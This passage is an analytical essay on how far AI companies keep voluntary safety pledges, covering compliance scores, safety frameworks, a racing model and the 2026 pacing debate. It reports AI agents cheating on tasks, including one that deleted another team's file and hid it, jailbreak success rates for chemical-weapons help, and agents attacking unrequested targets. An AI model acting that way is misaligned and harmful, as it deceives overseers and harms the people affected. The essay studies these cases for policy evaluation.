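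Companies scored an average of 17% for securing model weights, and eleven scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three tests, and only Anthropic described a programme against insider threats. The zeros matter more than the average because a thief can choose the worst-guarded company. Some of the zeros are probably harmless, since several of the eleven companies largely don't develop models, but the eleven also include Meta, Nvidia and Cohere, which do.

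The companies did best on marking AI-generated sound and images, with an average of 92%. That average is inflated because Wang and colleagues gave these points to companies that make no such models. Among the eight companies that do make them, the average was 84%. Every signatory reported what its models can do, which also helps to market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered all the risks named in the pledge.

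The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that joined that September averaged 45%. Apple, which joined ten months after that, scored lowest. The two-month difference in signing dates explains little of the gap between the two 2023 groups, since both had more than 15 months before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises were closer to what the first group was already doing.

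Membership of the Frontier Model Forum divides the companies even more clearly. Its six members took the top six places and averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. All six had signed in July 2023. Inflection, the only other company to sign then, scored 37%, no better than most of the late joiners, so signing early seems to matter little in itself. The Forum publishes technical guidance for its members and may have helped them, but they may also have been the most careful companies to begin with.

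Expanding the pledge from seven companies to 16 lowered the average score from 69% to 53% and the lowest from 37% to 13%. Whether this reduced safety depends on how capable the new signatories' models were.

### The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework

The Seoul commitments are simpler to test, because it is possible to check whether each signatory has published a safety framework. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, keeps a running list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Six had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. METR lists the other two separately. IBM had summarised its existing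 AI governance without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on its devices.

Eight of the 20 signatories had not clearly kept the one Seoul promise with a deadline. They included all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax) and Mistral, the only European one.

Newer evidence covers only some of these companies. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, graded companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) using evidence up to 3 June 2026. At that point, Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) still had no published framework. For 01.AI, MiniMax, Inflection and the Technology Innovation Institute, METR's list is the most recent evidence.

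DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, two of China's leading developers, have no framework either, but they never signed the Seoul text. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that both companies and 15 others signed a Chinese pledge in December 2024. Its signatories promised, among other things, to assess and red-team their models. Chinese rules also require a security assessment before a company launches a public AI service, but they mainly cover content and ordinary security rather than catastrophes. So a company without a framework may still test its models, but outsiders can't tell what it would do if the tests went badly.

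### What the published frameworks contain

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, rated the signatories in its Seoul Commitment Tracker days after the February 2025 deadline. It found that most of the 16 original signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not kept every part of the promise. This standard is strict, since a company falls short whether its framework lacks one element or it has published nothing. The group also credited many of the companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with addressing biological weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act on their own or deceive their developers.

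METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) makes it possible to see which parts are missing. METR checked the 12 published frameworks for nine elements:

| Element | Frameworks that have it | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
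| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full capabilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
| Timing of tests | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | None |
| Oversight of how the company follows the framework | 12 | None |
| A procedure for updates | 12 | None |

The first three elements in the table make up the central Seoul promise. Only the frameworks of Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all three, and these six also have all nine elements in the table. On this reading, only six of the 20 signatories had published what they promised by the end of 2025, although 12 had published something.

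Even those six frameworks may be weak, because METR checked only whether each element was present, not how good it was. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades the quality of 12 frameworks and finds a median score of about 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of each of its peers would score 54%, so the companies could improve a lot by copying one another, without waiting for new research.

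Some of the strongest frameworks have since weakened. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have diluted or dropped earlier promises to pause unilaterally if their models came close to a red line. These are four of the six companies whose frameworks had every element in December 2025. The Seoul text allows companies to change their approach if they publish the changes, so these changes don't clearly break the pledge. They also wouldn't show up in a count of published frameworks.

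### Grades for the leading developers

The Future of Life Institute's index covers much more than frameworks. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 headings, from whistleblowing rules to benchmark results, and sent each company a survey. A panel of seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, on a scale from F (0) to A+ (4.3). Each company's overall score is the average of its six area grades.

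Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28, Google DeepMind with 2.01 and Meta with 1.32. The other five scored below 1, and Mistral came last with 0.33. The average for the nine companies was 1.27, and only Meta scored close to that.

xAI fell from fourth place in the previous edition to seventh, with 0.65, and for the first time did not return the survey. According to the Future of Life Institute's full report, xAI has no procedure that connects its thresholds to decisions about releasing a model. METR, by contrast, had credited xAI's framework with conditions for halting deployment. Both findings can be right. METR checked whether the document contains such conditions, whereas the panel also looked for somebody with the authority to apply them. The framework describes its own thresholds and procedures as ones that xAI "may utilize", which leaves the company free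 not to.

The index is better evidence of how careful each company seems to a group of experts than of whether it has kept its promises, so a low grade doesn't show that a company has broken one. Only one of the 37 headings is about the Seoul commitments. Another records whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement against developing superintelligence, though no joint pledge requires companies to endorse it. The experts also decided for themselves how much weight to give each heading within an area.

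### How differently the models behave

Researchers can also test the models directly instead of relying on the documents. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. An agent cheats if it finds a shortcut that satisfies the scoring system without doing the job properly, or if it does something it shouldn't to reach its goal. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and did not report the deletion.

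Each model faced 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant. Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Between these extremes, two Anthropic models cheated in 4.1% of runs and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, according to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

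The test shows how much the behavior of models on the market varies, and it doesn't depend on what the companies choose to publish. But its figures don't measure compliance with any pledge, because no joint pledge sets a limit on cheating, and a company could break all its promises and still release a well-behaved model.

Giving each company a single score can hide large differences between its models. In the test, Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, a gap nearly as wide as the one between the best and worst models tested. The same Google policy document covers both. If a company keeps several models on sale, the least safe one may matter more to the public than the one described in its latest safety report.

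Gray Swan also tests how well safeguards hold when people try to trick a model into helping with chemical weapons, which is closer to what the pledges are about. A single attempt succeeded 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent and nobody blocked the account, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 12 attempts on Gemini and 50 on GPT. In practice, attempts are unlikely to be independent, and companies do ban users. Still, the fourfold difference in success rates might only delay a patient attacker.

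### Problems with the measures

Wang and colleagues gave no point when they found no evidence, but the companies had promised to publish their work for only one of the eight commitments. A zero is therefore better evidence of failure for some promises than for others. A reward for reporting flaws is useless if nobody knows about it, so a company that mentions no such scheme probably doesn't have one that works. Eight of the 16 companies scored zero on that promise, and most of those zeros are likely to be real failures. Companies have more reason to keep quiet about how they secure model weights, since publishing the details could help a thief. But five companies disclosed something about it, so complete silence doesn't seem necessary.

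Companies can also get no credit for safety work they don't publish. Zhang and colleagues note that DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks, but has not released the results. Disclosure can count against a company. OpenAI is the only company in the Future of Life Institute's index to disclose how its outside testing relates to its internal use of a model, and it revealed that the outside tests finished only after a period of broad internal use. Its rivals may do the same or worse, but they have not disclosed the information reviewers would need to criticise them for it.

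Other errors make companies look better than they are. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues observe that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are true. Errors in both directions may not cancel out, and they probably affect some companies much more than others.

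A bigger difficulty is that published documents don't show whether a company follows them. A promise to stop at a threshold requires nothing of a company until one of its models reaches that threshold. To judge whether the company has kept the promise, an outsider would need to know what the tests found, who saw the results and whether anyone overruled them. According to the index, for instance, OpenAI's leadership can override the company's own safety advisory group, but that doesn't show how often it has done so.

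It is hard to tell whether the pledges caused the good behaviour that researchers find. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks before the Seoul summit. Since 1 January 2026, a California law has required large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, so an American company that publishes a new one may only be obeying the law.

Apple's last place needs careful interpretation. Apple had about five months between signing and the cut-off for evidence, and it isn't a leading developer of frontier models. Some of the promises also barely apply to other low scorers, such as Scale AI and Palantir. But timing and relevance don't fully explain Apple's result, because it makes models that produce sound and images and was the only such company to score zero on marking their output.

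### The floor among companies that build frontier models

For weakest-link risks, the companies that matter are those whose models could do serious damage. No public list identifies them, but the Future of Life Institute chose the nine companies in its index mainly for the capability of their models. Seven of the nine signed the Seoul commitments. The table lists their results in order of overall index score.

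| Company | White House commitments met, end of 2024 | Framework elements, of 9, end of 2025 | Grade for safety framework, 2026 | Grade for risk assessment, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 9 | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 9 | C+ | C+ |
| Google | 77% | 9 | C | C+ |
| Meta | 67% | 9 | C− | D+ |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Did not sign | 0 | D− | F |
| xAI | Did not sign | 6 | D | D− |
| Mistral | Did not sign | 0 | F | F |

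The White House record looks much better without the companies that lack frontier models. Among the developers in the table that signed in 2023, the lowest score is Meta's 67%, compared with 13% for the whole group. But three of the table's seven developers never signed that pledge, and those three have the lowest grades in 2026. The 2023 scores therefore don't cover the companies most likely to be the least compliant signatories of a joint pledge.

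Mistral and Z.ai are the least compliant signatories on the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework, because neither has published one. It's less clear how much danger this creates. The Institute chose companies for its index partly to cover three continents, so inclusion doesn't prove that a company's models are among the most dangerous. If the two companies' models can't yet give an attacker serious help, the missing frameworks are a concern for future models. But if their current models can already do so, nobody outside the companies knows at what point either would hold a model back.

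All six signatories of the September 2026 White House accord have a framework, so the minimum standard on paper is higher in that group. xAI and Nvidia have the weakest documents. The case against xAI is stronger because it rests on different kinds of evidence. Its framework lacks three of METR's nine elements, the expert panel gave it an F overall, and Grok 4.7 cheated in about half of Gray Swan's runs. The panel and METR both relied on xAI's published framework, so their agreement isn't fully independent, but Gray Swan tested the model itself. Nvidia's framework has only five of the nine elements and no thresholds for dangerous capabilities. But the index doesn't grade Nvidia, and Nvidia's frontier models receive less scrutiny than those of the other five.

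Even the top-ranked companies have not shown that they are careful enough. The best grade for risk assessment is a C+, and the panel found almost no company with a truly independent review of its safety tests. If the lowest-ranked companies matched the leaders, the minimum standard would rise, but it would still depend on tests that the leaders mostly check themselves.

The public record doesn't show which signatory protects its model weights least well against theft. The Future of Life Institute leaves spending on weight protection out of its grades because companies so rarely disclose it. Wang and colleagues' scores for weight security date from 2024 and don't cover xAI, Mistral or Z.ai. A thief who probes the companies' defences could find the weakest before the public or the other signatories do.

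## How does one laggard lower what the others do?

xAI's weak framework and Mistral's missing one would matter less if the other companies kept their standards whatever their rivals did. But a reluctant company can hold out for a weaker text before anyone signs. Once a pledge is in force, a laggard can give careful companies an excuse to relax their safeguards, or make them afraid of falling behind.

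### Writing a text that everyone will sign

The political scientist Arild Underdal described the "law of the least ambitious program" in a 1980 study of fishing agreements in the north-east Atlantic. If an agreement needs the consent of all the important parties, it can contain only measures that the least enthusiastic one accepts. Suppose five AI companies would let an outside auditor block a release, but a sixth would accept only an auditor who writes reports. A pledge that all six sign would then let the auditor write reports but not block releases. The other five could still do more, but without a matching commitment from the sixth.

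The law applies when the parties judge an agreement purely on its merits. A government that offers contracts or threatens legislation may get a reluctant company to agree to more than it otherwise would. The organisers can also leave that company out, but then the pledge doesn't cover the company that most needs it.

Much of the wording of the joint pledges fits this account. A company that allows no outside evaluation can sign both the Seoul text and the Paris Call, and even Seoul's strict promise to stop lets each company set its own threshold. But we can't tell from the wording which company, if any, insisted on these terms. Governments may have wanted a long list of signatories, and in 2024 nobody knew how to write a good common threshold.

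A weak pledge can also produce a good compliance record. In 1996 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states seemed to comply so well with unenforced treaties because many of those treaties required little more than the states would have done anyway. They measured an agreement's depth by how far it moves the parties from what they would do without it. A deeper agreement usually makes cheating more profitable and so needs stronger enforcement. On this view, near-perfect compliance with a pledge that has no penalties suggests that the pledge is shallow.

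The AI companies' record partly matches this. They did best on promises that required little effort or sacrifice, such as describing what their models can do, and worse on more demanding ones, such as securing model weights or setting conditions for halting development.

But the Seoul promise probably did change some companies' behaviour. Wildeford reports in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42 published frameworks around the time of the deadline, the Paris summit in February 2025, and that Google DeepMind updated the one it had. The promise therefore seems to have had some effect on the companies that started with nothing, and very little on Anthropic and OpenAI, which already had frameworks. Even the newcomers may not have changed much, since a company could meet the deadline with a poor document. xAI's first draft consisted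 largely of placeholders, according to Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on the Midas Project's monitoring.

### Promises that depend on rivals

A conditional clause is a term in a company's safety framework that lets it relax a safeguard if a rival goes ahead without one. OpenAI added one to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards", OpenAI explained, it may adjust its own requirements. It would first have to

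- confirm rigorously that the risk landscape has changed;
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly;
- assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met these conditions, although outsiders could see whether it had made an announcement. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework after the Hugging Face break-in and after finding that a forthcoming model might have reached a critical level of hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

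Anthropic changed its promises more fundamentally. It had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds, though Mengesha noted that an earlier version also had a conditional clause. Gallagher reports that Anthropic dropped the promise to pause in February 2026. The version in force since July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), opens with recommendations for the whole industry. The company's own obligations now centre on a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, some of which outsiders review. An appendix covers "Commitments Related to Competitors".

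Google DeepMind and Meta also tied their February 2025 frameworks to what other developers do. Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta reserved its strictest tier, which required it to stop development, for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival's model already offered an attacker the same help, Meta's model would not meet that definition, and Meta could continue development without invoking an exception.

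The companies have a serious argument for such terms. Anthropic argues in its policy that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the newest models. PC Gamer quotes this passage and a remark by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

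A company has a good reason not to pause alone if its rivals would ignore the example. But any company that considers itself more careful than the others can use the same argument. If they all do, none of them pauses, and each can truthfully say that pausing alone would have achieved little.

Keeping an unconditional promise also has a downside. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result. But a company that must slow down alone if it finds a danger has a reason not to find one, so competition can weaken a framework even when its wording stays the same. GovAI, an AI governance research group, concludes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it is better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to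 retain commitments it won't follow. The group also worries that other companies will treat Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

### How one release could loosen several frameworks

Suppose a company releases a model that gives real help with biological weapons, without the safeguards its rivals use. If the rivals still had the terms described above, their standards could fall in this order:

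1. OpenAI confirms that the release has changed the risks, announces an adjustment and lowers its requirements, while staying stricter than the first company.
2. Google DeepMind now has two important rivals without similar protections, which gives it grounds to reconsider its own.
3. Meta finds that its next model would not uniquely enable an attack, because two others already offer similar help. The model falls outside the strictest tier.
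4. Anthropic, which no longer promises to pause alone, has even less reason to do so.

None of the four would need to break a written rule. OpenAI's conditions would slow the process, but the requirement to stay stricter than the rival allows a large drop. If OpenAI's safeguards rated 8 out of 10 and the careless company's rated 2, OpenAI could drop to 3 and still be stricter.

The condition about overall risk is also weakest when a rival's model is already unsafe, which is when it seems most needed. Attackers who can get help from that model gain little from a second unsafe one, so OpenAI could correctly conclude that relaxing its own safeguards would hardly raise the risk. The next company could reach the same conclusion. If the careless company later repairs its safeguards, the public is no safer, because attackers can turn to the companies that relaxed theirs. The April 2025 announcement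 has no provision for restoring the stricter requirements once the rival improves. If the danger is loss of control rather than misuse, each relaxation adds to the total risk immediately.

The evidence that a laggard has lowered what other companies do is incomplete. All four companies in the example have weakened their promises to pause. Anthropic gave competition as a reason, but Kaplan spoke of competitors in general, not of a particular laggard's release. The companies may instead have responded to the same commercial pressure.

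xAI offers the nearest real example of a trigger. In August 2025 it published a framework that barred it from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit didn't apply to a model for coding. Gallagher does not report that any rival cited this release when relaxing its own rules. OpenAI also needed no rival's lapse to read its framework generously. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classed as highly capable in cybersecurity, without clearly meeting the framework's standard for safeguards against misalignment. It said that the wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards were meant only for models that could also act on their own over long periods.

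### Racing against a less restrained rival

A company that keeps every safeguard can still respond to a rival by working faster. Wildeford points out that companies that skip precautions move faster, spend less and may take customers from the rest, which puts pressure on everyone to follow. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out when two companies that care only about profit would still hold back.

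In their model, each firm continuously chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold X, which stands for the state of safety research and society's preparedness, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. The danger depends on how far the more capable firm is above the threshold:

D = max(A₁, A₂) − X

where A₁ and A₂ are the firms' capabilities. If D is zero or less, there is no risk. Above zero, disaster can strike at any moment, at a rate that stays the same or rises as D grows, and it ends both firms' profits permanently.

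The less restrained developer therefore sets the risk for both. If one firm pauses at the threshold and the other keeps racing, the danger grows as fast as if both were racing. Under the formula, a reckless firm also adds no risk until it overtakes the leader. This does not hold for misuse, because attackers may well choose an older model if its safeguards are weaker.

Until disaster strikes, firm 1 earns profits at the rate e^(αA₁ − βA₂), and firm 2's profits follow the same formula with the firms swapped. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate β, so if both advance equally, both firms' profits still grow at rate α − β.

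Whether restraint can last depends on what Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard. This is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the threshold exactly as profitable as it is under the actual, changing risk. They compare it with two cutoffs:

- **Only racing**, if the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β). That cutoff is the extra profit growth both firms get if they race together instead of keeping pace with safety. When the danger is smaller than this, even firms that could trust each other would rather race, and lasting restraint from an even start at the threshold is not an equilibrium.
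- **Racing or restraint**, if the hazard lies between the cutoffs. Both firms do better if both hold back, but a firm whose rival always races does best by racing too.
- **Only restraint**, if the hazard is above (1 − g)α, the extra growth that a firm gets from its own racing whatever its rival does. Constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does.

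With α = 2 and β = 1, values that Fudenberg and Koh use in their examples, the cutoffs are as follows:

| Speed of safety progress (g) | Only racing | Racing or restraint | Only restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Hazard below 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.0 | Above 1.0 |
| 0.9 | Hazard below 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.2 | Above 0.2 |

Faster safety research favours restraint, because companies sacrifice less growth to keep pace with it. But between the cutoffs both outcomes remain possible, as in the minimum-effort game.

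With g = 0.5, a hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, two firms that start at the threshold and keep pace with it forever each expect total profits worth 0.40 times their initial rate of profit. If both race, each expects 0.345. If one firm has a small lead and slows down until its rival catches up, but the rival never slows and the race resumes, the leader expects 0.340, slightly less than if it had raced from the start. Both firms prefer mutual restraint, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone.

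In the middle range, firms hold back only if they expect cheating to be punished. One strategy that works is for both firms to hold back until either cheats, and then for both to race forever. The threat keeps them careful, but it also means that a single lapse can end restraint for both. This is the clearest account of how one laggard could bring down a pledge that the other signatories sincerely prefer to keep.

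Secrecy makes cheating more attractive. AI companies use models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that see each other's progress only after a delay. A firm that starts racing in secret builds up a lead before its rival reacts, and then keeps it. In the example above, with a constant hazard of 0.9, the value of cheating is 0.345 if the rival notices at once and rises towards 0.417 as the delay grows. Restraint is worth 0.40, so it survives only if the delay is short. If the hazard is high enough, restraint remains possible however long the delay. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies can benefit from revealing their internal progress, for example to evaluators who work inside the company.

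The model leaves out a good deal. It has only two firms, and they can't affect how fast safety research advances. In a disaster they lose only their profits, although Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if firms also counted some of the harm to society. Nobody can measure the effective hazard for real AI companies. The model is most useful for showing what people disagree about when they argue over a slowdown.

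### The September 2026 dispute over pacing

That argument became public on 12 September 2026, when Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, called for slower progress in AI capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His two reasons were that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and that a large group of agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack in the Hugging Face break-in. Similar, less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

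Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outsiders confirm they have done so. It doesn't mean halting training. Each company would first give embedded evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators immediately, without waiting for anyone else.

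Several rivals agreed. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised within hours to admit evaluators on similar terms, and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Fudenberg and Koh report that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also voiced support. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had already written that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes his hope that voluntary slowdowns would become common "until shared safety bars are established".

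Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, arguing that every lab already had the responsibility and the incentive to move at a safe pace, and that companies faced "significant liability" if their models caused harm. Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to make it safe and secure. "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would," he wrote, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said AI companies should "run as fast as they can". President Trump also rejected a slowdown, partly because it might help China.

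In the model, Zuckerberg's position makes sense if the danger to a company's own profits is above the upper cutoff, because each company would then have reason to hold back whatever its rivals did. If the danger is between the cutoffs, Amodei's case for coordination is stronger, since companies may end up racing although all would prefer not to. Below the lower cutoff, profit-seeking companies would not keep to a slower pace even if they could all watch one another, so restraint would need some other motive or a law. Which case applies depends largely on how much of a disaster's cost would fall on the company that caused it. Zuckerberg's appeal to liability depends on that share being large, which Askell and colleagues doubted.

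Other critics distrust the motives of the companies that want to coordinate. Fudenberg and Koh cite warnings by the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. Amodei gives the critics some support when he promises in his essay that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

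Whether pacing protects the leaders depends on the rule. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader slows down while its rival races to catch up, so the leader gives up its advantage. A limit that applied only at the frontier would have a similar effect. A limit that slowed every company equally would keep them in their current order, and expensive requirements for building large models could keep newcomers out. So the charge that pacing protects the leaders is a good reason to examine a proposal's design, but it doesn't show that a slowdown is unnecessary.

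Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI signed the White House accord together with Meta and Nvidia. The accord provides for outside auditors but doesn't limit the pace of development. Underdal's law would predict this, given that Zuckerberg, Huang and the president who hosted the signing all opposed a coordinated slowdown. But the supporters of a slowdown might not have agreed on a limit among themselves either, so the outcome doesn't prove that the opponents' presence caused the omission.

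### Companies that stay above the floor

Meta's delay of Muse suggests that companies don't always match their least careful rival, as does a later delay at Anthropic. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its work on alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable.

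Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It was a real sacrifice, and a company that simply matched the least compliant signatory would not have made it. But the evidence for both delays comes from the companies themselves, and both seem to have stayed among the leaders. The delays don't show what Anthropic or Meta would do if safety required waiting long enough for several rivals to overtake them.

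A careful company may also lead others to improve. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which rivals copy good practices to compete for staff, customers and favourable coverage. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. Amodei claims that once a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. OpenAI's promise to admit embedded evaluators, made within hours of Anthropic's, is better evidence, because outsiders can see both promises and their order.

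Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the recruiting effect exists but thinks the drawbacks outweigh it, because Anthropic is also racing to build more powerful AI, which encourages its rivals to do the same, and because even its best practice is "woefully inadequate". He also suspects that some candidates praise a practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, which could mislead its rivals about what recruits want.

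For weakest-link risks, the pull toward higher standards has to reach the companies at the bottom. The examples so far come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, three of the four highest-ranked companies in the Future of Life Institute's index. Musk, whose xAI came seventh of nine, also endorsed Amodei's plan, but Grech remarks that this three-word endorsement required no sacrifice from him.

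## What happened in industries that policed themselves without penalties?

AI companies have signed joint pledges only since 2023, so there has been little time to see what the pledges changed. The American chemical industry has run a joint safety programme called Responsible Care since 1989. Most chemical companies never joined, and both members and non-members must report their larger releases of toxic chemicals to the government. This has let researchers compare the two groups over many years.

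### One company's accident and everyone's reputation

On 3 December 1984 a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked methyl isocyanate, a poisonous gas. The gas killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people, according to Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008). American chemical companies that had nothing to do with the plant suffered too. Insurers became reluctant to cover any business that handled chemicals, even one that posed no danger to the public. A Dow executive recalled learning that a company could have the best record in the world and still be hurt by another company's accident.

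Barnett and King argue that the companies shared a reputation. Outsiders couldn't easily tell a careful company from a careless one, so they held each accident against the whole industry. To measure this, Barnett and King tracked the share prices of 735 companies with chemical operations after 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 that injured or killed someone, excluding Bhopal. They estimated how much each company's share price should have moved with the stock market in the five days after an accident, and compared that with how much it actually moved.

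An average accident cost rivals in the same line of business about 0.3% of their market value before Bhopal, and about 1.1% between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care. The later figure is close to the 1.0% that companies lost when they had an accident themselves, averaged over the whole period.

Careful companies therefore had a financial reason to worry about careless ones. Nash studied the environmental codes of American trade associations and found them only in industries that the public distrusted or thought inherently unsafe.

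### What the members promised

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, later renamed the American Chemistry Council, had about 180 members, which together made most of the industry's output. From October 1989 it required all of them to adopt Responsible Care. The programme had ten guiding principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes covered emergency planning with local communities, pollution, plant safety, workers' health, transport, and the safety of products after sale.

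The codes told companies what to do but set no targets for the results. For example, the pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying by how much. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that a company could comply by phasing out a dangerous solvent or by using less paper in its offices. The Seoul commitments give AI companies similar freedom by letting each one set its own thresholds.

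Each company assessed its own progress every year and its chief executive signed the assessment, but the programme required no outside check. The association said it would expel any company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had expelled none by the time King and Lenox wrote. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another.

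At regional meetings, the heads of leading companies did put some pressure on lagging ones to follow the codes. By 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted versions of the programme, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity, counting a pound of arsenic as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. To score each plant, they predicted its emissions from its size and line of business, then measured how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction. They compared the association's members with companies outside it.

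In 1990, 130 of the companies took part. They tended to be large, well known and focused on chemicals, as expected of companies with the most to lose from a bad reputation. They also tended to be dirtier than expected for their size and business, and to work in dirtier parts of the industry. King and Lenox treat this as a sign of adverse selection, the tendency of a scheme with weak checks to attract the members with the most to hide. But the association had imposed Responsible Care on companies that already belonged to it, so most of these members had not joined for the sake of the programme. The companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 are a better test of adverse selection. They too were dirtier for their type than the companies that stayed out, but so were the companies that left. King and Lenox saw no rush of dirty companies to join.

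Members did not improve faster than non-members. In one statistical model, they improved significantly more slowly. A second model, which corrects for fixed differences between companies, showed no significant difference, but its estimate was based only on the few companies that joined or left during the period.

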